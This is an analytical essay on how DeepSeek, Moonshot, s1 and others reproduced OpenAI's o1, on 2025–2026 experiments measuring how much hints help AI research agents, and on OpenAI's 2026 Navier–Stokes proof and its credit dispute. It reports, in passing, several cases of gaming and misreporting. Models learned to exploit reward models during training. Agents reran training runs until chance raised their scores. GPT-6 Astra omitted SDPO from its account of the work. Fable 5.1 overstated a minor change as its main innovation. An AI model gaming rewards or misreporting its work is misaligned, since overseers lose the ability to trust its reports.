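Some rivals probably weren't very surprised by o1. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Nathan Lambert traced leaks about the project back to November 2023, when it was known as Q*. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* described combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Laboratories that already believed in this combination would have learned little from o1, just as Kurchatov learned little from Hiroshima.

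### Guesses about tree search

AlphaGo also gave outsiders a specific idea of how o1 might work. It chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible moves and uses the results to decide which to explore further. A language model could search in the same way, with a step of reasoning in place of each move. The search would need some way to judge unfinished reasoning, and one candidate was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step instead of only the final answer. This was a sensible guess, because OpenAI had published research on such models in 2023 and had used a learned scoring function to get its best AIME score.

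*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether search could make GPT-4o reason like o1. In one method, GPT-4o split a problem into smaller ones, wrote four answers to each and picked the best before moving on. A mistake in an early step could spoil every later one, and GPT-4o solved 7.8% of 90 AIME problems this way, compared with 12.2% when it answered directly. Choosing the best of eight complete answers raised its score to 13.3%, while o1-preview solved 44%. These results are evidence against adding search to a model that hasn't had o1's training, but they don't show whether search would have helped during training.

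In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1. They treated search as the way o1 thinks, partly because it had succeeded in AlphaGo, and recommended turning the single reward for a correct answer into rewards for individual steps. They had also studied OpenAI's sample chains of thought and identified six habits, such as correcting mistakes and proposing alternatives. So three months after OpenAI announced o1, a capable team was still recommending a more complicated method than the one DeepSeek published a month later.

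OpenAI's post described reinforcement learning on a single chain of thought and did not mention a search tree. Taken literally, it pointed to the simpler method, but readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had left something out. The French bomb designers had similar doubts about Cook's message.

### The November previews

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on November 20, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Alibaba's Qwen team followed about a week later with QwQ-32B-Preview, a model with 32 billion weights that anyone could download. Neither company explained its method at the time.

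QwQ solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it scored 54.5%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%. These questions require more factual knowledge, and a small model stores less of it.

Ten weeks is much less than the seven months DeepMind needed to surpass GPT-3. But a team can turn an existing language model into a reasoning model without training a new one from scratch, and DeepSeek and Alibaba already had strong models. Both companies may also have started before September.

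### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with a paper that it later revised and expanded for *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone.

For each question, the model writes 16 solutions, and a program checks the final answers. In mathematics, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, which we can ignore here. The training program then compares each solution's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

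A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the solution's advantage. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

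The program also limits how much a single update can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a long training run.

This procedure does not include any evaluation of the reasoning itself. Even so, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions grew much longer without any instruction to lengthen them, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. This fits OpenAI's description of o1 learning to correct itself.

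R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the second model, R1, in four stages:

1. They collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had another model and human annotators make them readable, and trained the base model on them.
2. They applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They used the resulting model to write many new solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. They added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole set.
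4. They finished with more reinforcement learning, adding rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit these rewards when training went on for longer.

All this work raised the AIME score by only two points, from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 79.8%, after a drop to 59% in the first stage. But the score on one test of general helpfulness rose from 25% to 88%. Most of the complicated recipe went into making the model pleasant to use, since a method that can be described in a few sentences had already produced most of its mathematical ability.

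Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took another 80 hours. Guo and colleagues put the total cost, including preparing examples, at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds about $6 million for the base model.

A developer that had rolled R1 back to its base model but kept the recipe would need about twelve days of computing to repeat everything. If it had also kept the readable examples from the first stage, it could skip R1-Zero and finish in about four days, for less than $100,000. Lambert predicted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that most other researchers would skip R1-Zero too, because they didn't need it.

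### What DeepSeek tried that failed

The $294,000 covers only the runs that worked. DeepSeek first tried several approaches that did not, including both of the popular guesses about o1.

Guo and colleagues ran into three problems with process reward models. It was hard to define a step. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels took too long to collect in large numbers. Finally, the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model. The benefits did not justify the extra computation.

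Tree search failed partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess. When the team limited the number of branches, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on another model to judge which branches were promising, and the team found that model very hard to train.

The method that eventually worked also failed on smaller models. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights wrote longer answers but mostly repeated themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The method worked only when the team moved to models with 32 billion weights or more. A laboratory that tried it on a small model to save money could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

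A poor choice of settings could be just as misleading. In one comparison, proximal policy optimization, an older and more common learning algorithm, did considerably worse than GRPO when the team left one setting at its usual default of 0.95, but almost as well when they changed it to 1.0. The search model allows for such failures.

In its announcement, OpenAI did not say whether to reward steps or final answers, whether to use tree search or sample complete solutions, or whether a small model would be enough. If we treat these as three independent choices with two equally likely options each, there were eight combinations to try, and identifying the right one required three bits of information, which DeepSeek's paper supplied in January 2025. Guo and colleagues do not say how many months or chip-hours their failed attempts took, so no one outside DeepSeek can calculate how much time or computing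 the paper saved other laboratories. They also caution that these failures don't prove that the other methods can't work.

### Kimi k1.5 and s1

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Its team reported 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and also used neither tree search nor process reward models. The two companies had therefore arrived at much the same simplification before either could read the other's paper. The information public in 2024 was evidently enough to find it, at least for a company with a strong base model.

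At the end of January, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), a group mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington, published a far cheaper method in *s1*. They collected 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and answer for each. They selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained an existing Qwen model with 32 billion weights on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost well under $100 to rent.

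The Qwen model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised it to 56.7% with a method they called budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This stopped helping after about six repetitions.

Training on 1,000 examples selected at random, by variety alone or by length alone gave AIME scores about 30 points lower on average than training on the carefully chosen set. Training on all 59,029 examples brought little gain over the chosen set. Only 54% of the answers in the chosen set were correct, so the model seems to have learned mainly how to approach a problem.

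The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, as reported by OpenAI, Guo and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Model | Released or announced | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 |
| o1, December version | December 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
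| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| s1-32B | January 2025 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores of R1 and the December version of o1 differ by less than one problem. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 closely matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was weaker on science questions.

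s1's low price is misleading as a measure of what it costs to reproduce o1. Its makers needed Google's reasoning model to write the examples, and s1 still scored slightly below that model's 60% on the AIME. If a developer rolled back its only reasoning model, it could use the same shortcut only if it had kept some of the model's outputs or could use a competitor's model.

### Whether the copies scale like o1

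OpenAI had also reported that o1's scores rose with thinking time, and researchers disagree about whether the same is true of the copies. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that R1 matched o1's performance, but that none of the many attempts to replicate o1 had openly reproduced clear test-time scaling.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, had QwQ, R1 and several smaller models answer every question five times, then sorted the answers by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. When a model got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, the right answers were shorter on average.

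They also prompted some of the models to keep revising their answers for 40 more rounds. QwQ got worse. Two mid-sized models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 improved at first and then levelled off. These two usually kept their original answer when it was wrong. None of the models corrected more than 10% of its wrong answers.

This is a good reason not to assume that more thinking always helps, but it doesn't show that o1 is different. A model may write a long answer because it is stuck, so long answers could be less accurate even if extra thinking time helps. Outsiders also couldn't run the same revision test on o1, because OpenAI had hidden its reasoning. Wu and colleagues had measured the length of o1's reasoning and found it similar for right and wrong answers to the same kind of task. R1-Zero's scores and answer lengths also rose together during training, as one would expect from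 OpenAI's account of o1.

### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's outputs

If DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's answers, R1 would be evidence about the value of distillation rather than the value of knowing that o1 existed. In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had proof of distillation by DeepSeek, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" but did not describe it. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed any specific evidence.

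DeepSeek denied part of this. Scientific American reports that its researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check the denial directly.

The available evidence mostly supports DeepSeek's claim that it did not copy its model's reasoning from OpenAI. The base model's knowledge ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, which would have been the most useful material to copy. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough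 without OpenAI's examples.

DeepSeek's experiments show why a company might be tempted to train on another model's outputs. Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning and reached 47% on the AIME. When they trained the same base model on R1's outputs instead, it reached 72.6%.

### Whether DeepSeek needed the news

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in December 2024 that it is "(relatively) easy to copy" something that you know works. International Intrigue quoted the post after R1's release. In an interview published by CEO Interviews, Altman explained why several companies' coding models had become useful at about the same time, saying that it is much easier to "go do it with vigor" once people know something is possible.

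DeepSeek already had much of the method before o1, so the news of o1 may well have given it vigour rather than technical knowledge. Its researchers had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in February 2024, seven months before o1, and had used it to train a model to do mathematics. Entrepreneur reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed DeepSeek's success to new ideas built on other people's published work.

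DeepSeek may even have found the central result before OpenAI announced it. Guo and colleagues describe applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released in August 2024. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. (This seems at odds with their failures on other small models, though a model that specialises in mathematics may be easier to start from.) One sentence in the paper seems to place these experiments before the launch of o1. But the stated purpose was to use a base model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's output. That requires only that the base model be older than o1, so the run itself could have taken place months later.

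Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that led to o1. This is stronger evidence than DeepSeek's own account, since OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of copying that same week and had little reason to give it credit. Both claims can be true, because a company can discover a method independently and still train on a rival's outputs.

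All the teams that tried to reproduce o1 had read OpenAI's announcement, so it can't explain why DeepSeek matched o1 within 130 days when most of the others did not. DeepSeek also had a base model with 671 billion weights, a suitable algorithm and hundreds of chips. It would probably have produced something like R1 during 2025 even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret, though perhaps some months later. Teams without those advantages gained much more from DeepSeek's paper than from OpenAI's announcement. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

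## 2025 and 2026: experiments on what AI agents gain from hints

Researchers can test how much a hint helps an AI agent by giving the same agent the same problem many times and changing only what they tell it. They can't do this for DeepSeek's R1, because nobody can rerun 2024 without OpenAI's announcement to see how long DeepSeek would have taken to build it.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Contestants race to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a set prediction error on one machine with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the record time from 45 minutes to less than three. Contestants publish their training scripts, so the researchers knew exactly which changes had produced each improvement.

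### Nineteen improvements to a small model

For each of 19 pairs of successive records, Zhao and colleagues gave an agent the script behind the first record and asked it to match the speed of the second. In some runs the agent got no help. In others it got pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the changed code), a description in plain English, a short text written like a research paper, or a combination of these. The description supplies direction knowledge, while the pseudocode is closer to a recipe.

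They scored each attempt by the fraction of the speed-up it recovered:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old, t_new and t_agent are the training times of the record the agent started from, the next record and the agent's script. If the old record is 10 minutes, the next one is 8 and the agent's script takes 9, the agent has recovered half of the speed-up. If its script is slower than the one it started with, the score is negative.

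The researchers tested four models, each with five search methods. In the simplest method, the agent wrote many separate versions and kept the fastest, while in the others it improved earlier versions. They carried out 6,840 runs of up to 20 hours each, with at most an hour for each script.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows the percentage that each model recovered with hints, averaged over the five search methods.

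| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 9 | 18 | 23 |

OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode, whichever search method it used. The description of the same change helped it little or not at all. o3-mini's best result was 46%, with all three hints and one of the five search methods. With the other four methods, it did worse with all three hints than with pseudocode alone.

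Even with an outline of every step, o3-mini recovered at most half of the speed-up. In the search model, each trial of the right approach has an independent one-in-two chance of working. With even roughly that chance, these agents would almost always have succeeded, because they could test about 20 scripts for each improvement. Their failures were probably not independent, because an agent that misunderstood a change or could not program it would keep failing for the same reason.

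Most of the agents' first attempts crashed, and as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's searches went on, its crashing scripts came to outnumber its working ones. Some of the models may have seen the winning scripts during training, but if so, it evidently did not help them much.

### Why some hints made things worse

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint, it often left the script unchanged, which neither improved nor broke it. With one, it attempted a complicated change, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it wrote faulty code. When R1 received all three hints together, its average rose to 34%. A single hint may have prompted R1 to rewrite the script without giving it enough information to do so correctly.

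More information did not always help. One of the records relied on FlexAttention, a programming tool released in August 2024, which may have been too recent to appear in the training data of R1 and o3-mini. When the researchers added an explanation of the tool, with examples, to the prompt, R1's score on that record fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's fell from 10% to 6%.

*InnovatorBench* (2025), a set of AI research tasks, suggests that whether a solution helps an agent depends on the task. When the researchers gave an agent the correct solution, its scores rose on tasks that involved designing a reward or a loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). The hard part of those tasks was finding the idea, which the agent no longer had to do. Its scores fell on tasks that involved building or filtering a dataset, because it tried to copy the solution exactly and could not program it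 well enough.

In one test on a mathematical problem, an AI search program did better when given working code than when given only the name of an approach. *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (2026) tested a program that uses a language model to search for mathematical constructions. Without a hint, its best constructions scored 0.352 on average. When the researchers named a family of constructions to try, the program used that family in all three runs, but the average fell to 0.327. When they supplied crude code from the same family, which scored 0.273, the program improved it to an average of 0.358.

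The researchers blame the family, which they call inferior for the version of the problem tested. But in another condition they supplied a stronger program from that family, and it scored 0.374 before any search, higher than every run without a hint. So the family may have been good enough, and the model may have been unable to turn the family's name into a good program within 120 attempts. With only three runs per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

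### Why the gains vanished in a chain

In the main speedrun experiment, agents always started from a human-written script. Zhao and colleagues also tested o3-mini when it had to build each improvement on its own previous script. They gave it all three hints and the search method that had worked best. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it recovered 60% of the second.

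Part of this decline may come from how the score is calculated. Scores could fall even if the agent worked as well as before, because an agent that recovers 60% of the first improvement starts the second one behind the human record. Suppose that the improvements are equally large, that the agent gains 60% of an improvement each time, and that the score is still measured from the human record. After the first improvement, the agent is 0.4 of an improvement behind, so its second score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It is then 0.8 behind, so its third score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

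The real improvements differed in size, and the agent probably also got worse. Each hint described how to change the human script, which o3-mini's own script no longer matched. A mistake in an early version could also make a later change fail, even if the agent made that change correctly.

### Reinventing a recent training method

The speedrun tasks are small, and the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment date from early 2025. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, whose results Owen and Bye published in October 2026, is a more demanding test with newer models. In that experiment, two models reran nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance.

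The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way of improving a pretrained language model. Each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

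Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. The 15% figure compares scores after similar training times and excludes gains from lucky reruns. A more generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower. Sol's improvement also seems to have come from older methods it already had access to.

Of the newer models that had probably memorised SDPO, GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the supplied code for that name. Fable 5.1 also started to build SDPO but dropped it after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

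A human engineer who knew that SDPO had worked for someone else would have had good reason to suspect a bug. Fable 5.1 probably had the same information in its weights but still treated its failed experiments as a reason to give up. Learning of a success during training may therefore not make an agent persist the way news of a rival's success can make a person persist.

In a separate test, Fable 5 received the paper's text. The researchers expected this to help even more than memorised details, but Fable 5 fell short of the original score, as Astra and Fable 5.1 had.

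The agents in both experiments still found execution hard after they knew the direction. o3-mini could not reproduce most of a speed-up from an outline of the code, and much stronger models could not fully reproduce a published method. But InnovationEval tested only one method, SDPO, and some others are probably much easier to reproduce.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers found the opposite problem. They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the people who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs. Their engineering only had to produce experiments that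 ran, whereas Fable 5 had to make a particular method work as well as its inventors had. An agent can evidently program well enough for the first task but not the second.

### Newer agents on the speedrun

Agents have improved a lot since Zhao and colleagues tested them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that four official speedrun records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited an agent along with a human. METR called the agents' contributions "relatively shallow".

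In July, METR (2026) reported six runs that started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when the researchers retested the scripts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR compared them with human contestants, for whom a 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of labour. The agents matched what humans would have achieved with the same money until spending reached about $3,000, and then fell behind. None of these agents was copying a known improvement, so they had to find improvements as well as program them.

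Another version of the speedrun counts training steps instead of time and lets contestants change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on it for about two weeks in the spring. They could read the ideas that human contestants were posting. After the two agents had done roughly 10,000 training runs, Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. In one session, the organisers required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

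The agents were far better at combining and tuning known methods than at finding new ones, but they also discarded some good methods. In the first session they tried a method called SOAP and dropped it, perhaps because they had not adjusted basic settings such as the learning rate to suit it. In the last session SOAP was part of both agents' best scripts, so the right approach had failed its first trial, as it had with DeepSeek's small models.

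In August, Prime Intellect published its larger study, with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim stood at 2,600. They knew that a better method existed but had to find it themselves. Fable 5's best run reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, which closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

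Fable 5's 82% without a hint is not directly comparable with o3-mini's 46% with three hints. Prime Intellect reported each model's best run and let promising runs continue for days, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged over 19 tasks and several runs. Fable 5 also had one large gap to close, so it could use any combination of improvements. Even so, the best agents in 2026 could clearly recover much more of a known gain than those of early 2025. Prime Intellect reports that agents without internet access recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on NanoGPT-Bench, a different version of the speedrun.

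The August study also suggests that execution was the main difficulty. Almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, all similar to published methods. The weaker models abandoned an idea after one disappointing run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change this way. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the script had changed. Fable 5 also began testing changes in pairs, because two changes that each made the script worse could improve it together.

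### A test of existence knowledge alone

Every agent in Prime Intellect's August study knew that a better method existed, so the results don't show how much this knowledge helped. None of these experiments clearly isolates the effect of knowing that something is achievable. Isolating it would require comparing agents that know only that someone has succeeded with otherwise identical agents that don't know this.

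The researcher could use a problem like the optimizer speedrun and divide the runs at random into five groups:

1. The first group learns that nobody knows whether an improvement is possible.
2. The second gets the same message and some encouragement to keep trying, but no further information.
3. The third learns that another team has found a better method.
4. The fourth also learns the general approach.
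5. The fifth receives the full recipe, including code.

The second group is necessary because any encouraging sentence might make an agent work harder. If the third group did no better than the second, the news itself would not have helped. The researcher should not tell the third group the other team's score, because the size of an improvement can be a clue to how it was made.

Agents must also be free to stop, because knowing that a capability is achievable should most affect their decision to stop. In August, Prime Intellect instructed agents never to stop, and Zhao and colleagues gave every run the same search budget. Under either rule, the knowledge could help only by making an agent examine its failures more carefully.

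Some agents give up when left to themselves. In Prime Intellect's spring experiment, Opus 4.7 repeatedly reported that it had run out of options, although it had been instructed to continue. Late in the first session it stopped for about two and a half hours, until a person told it to keep going. Its best script at around that time needed 3,100 steps. It later got down to 2,930, largely by using ideas that human contestants had posted. An agent told that somebody had already reached 2,930 might have taken longer to give up.

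The experiment should use a problem whose better method is newer than the agent's training data, so that the first group can't remember it. It should also be a problem on which the fifth group usually succeeds. If agents fail even with the full recipe, all five groups will perform much the same, and the experiment won't show whether existence knowledge helps. SDPO would therefore have been a poor choice for Fable 5. Before each run, the researcher should ask the agent how likely it thinks an improvement is, because the news should matter most to doubtful agents.

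The experiment would need many runs, because agents are erratic. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human researchers' own solution. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. If that is the average difference and the results follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50-step difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need

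2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (48/50)² ≈ 14.5

or 15 runs per group. Five groups would make 75 runs. If each took a day on eight chips, the whole experiment would use 14,400 chip-hours, about as much as Prime Intellect spent in the spring. Detecting a 25-step difference would take four times as many runs.

That calculation is for scores after a fixed time. If agents could stop when they liked, the researcher would also record how much computing each one used before succeeding or giving up, and how many gave up on a problem they could have solved. The researcher could then give the same news to agents working on a script that nobody knows how to improve, and measure how much computing a false report makes them waste.

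## 2026: AI proofs that followed word of a rival's success

On September 1, 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard a false rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They put an unreleased model to work on all the problems that were still open, and by September 5 it had resolved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

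The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official statement has four versions, and settling any one of them is enough. Versions A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D say that a flow with a smooth outside force can blow up. Without viscosity (ν = 0), the equations become the Euler equations, which mathematicians often study alongside them.

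### What OpenAI heard

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the attempt to the rumours and to a jump in the abilities of a model that the company had been training since August 28. The rumours credited Anthropic's models, and Sam Altman wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too", in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

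Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour, and his findings are included in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts from those days. He learned that in the original version, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, "true". None of the OpenAI employees spreading the rumour could trace it to anyone outside OpenAI.

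The real result was about the Euler equations. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used several companies' AI models to prove that a fluid without viscosity can blow up under a smooth force. By August 22 they had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. They described the work as a personal collaboration. So the rumour was about the wrong problems, and its answer for Navier–Stokes was also wrong, since "true" would have meant version A or B.

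OpenAI's researchers didn't depend on these details. They gave each version of the problem, along with some easier problems, to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents worked on one of the easier problems for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof in their prompts. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents proved versions C and D about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

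The rumour therefore helped to start the search, but OpenAI used its agents' own Euler proof to decide where to concentrate it. The company would probably have tried its new model on famous problems soon anyway. If it would otherwise have waited a month, the rumour brought the proof forward by a month but did not shorten the 88 hours of work. Other people were also getting close. The mathematician Terence Tao saw no reason in principle why Buckmaster and Alpöge's method could not be extended to Navier–Stokes, and Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for mathematical AI, thought the result was a few months away on an ordinary budget.

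OpenAI's staff believed the rumour throughout. When they contacted the pair on September 6, they expected to find a rival solution of Navier–Stokes and offered to release both solutions together. The false report had led to an actual solution, which can happen only if the problem is solvable and the searchers don't rely on the report's errors.

### Whether OpenAI also knew the method

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned more than the fact that a solution existed. He and Alpöge published their results late on September 7, sooner than they had planned. In an accompanying statement, Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after word of their work reached the company, and that its proof used a smooth outside force, the same route he and Alpöge had quietly chosen. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

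The two sides largely agree about the timing and partly agree about the method. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way from Alpöge and Buckmaster, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. He denied that anyone had prompted the model with their work. When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's proof, he thought it looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than the one they had published.

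The similarity could be innocent, because the general approach was already public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with Diego Córdoba. They combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers made the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams found ways to keep the force smooth. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's paper cites this earlier work and follows a closely related strategy. OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the papers without a tip.

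A tip as short as the word "forcing" would still have been valuable, because OpenAI would then have known to drop versions A and B and read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path based partly on rumours of a strategy, though he called the suspicion about chat data unfair. But OpenAI says it used computing power on all four versions, which a company with that tip would have had little reason to do.

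The suspicion about chat data is harder to settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster noted that the new model's training began after he and Alpöge had found their result. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' text by default, but that people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* suggests that OpenAI could help resolve the question by releasing its agents' logs, and that it also matters which accounts the pair used. Another mathematician, Thom, has a similar complaint. Notebookcheck reports that when he asked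 whether OpenAI's system could have reached his chats, the company said it had not, and that he now thinks this answer covered only direct access.

If the model had learned the pair's drafts in training, its agents would have started with much of the method, and their speed would be weak evidence of the value of a rumour. The Euler results make this less likely, because a model that had learned the drafts would be more likely to reproduce the pair's theorem, which includes an outside force, than to prove a different one by another method.

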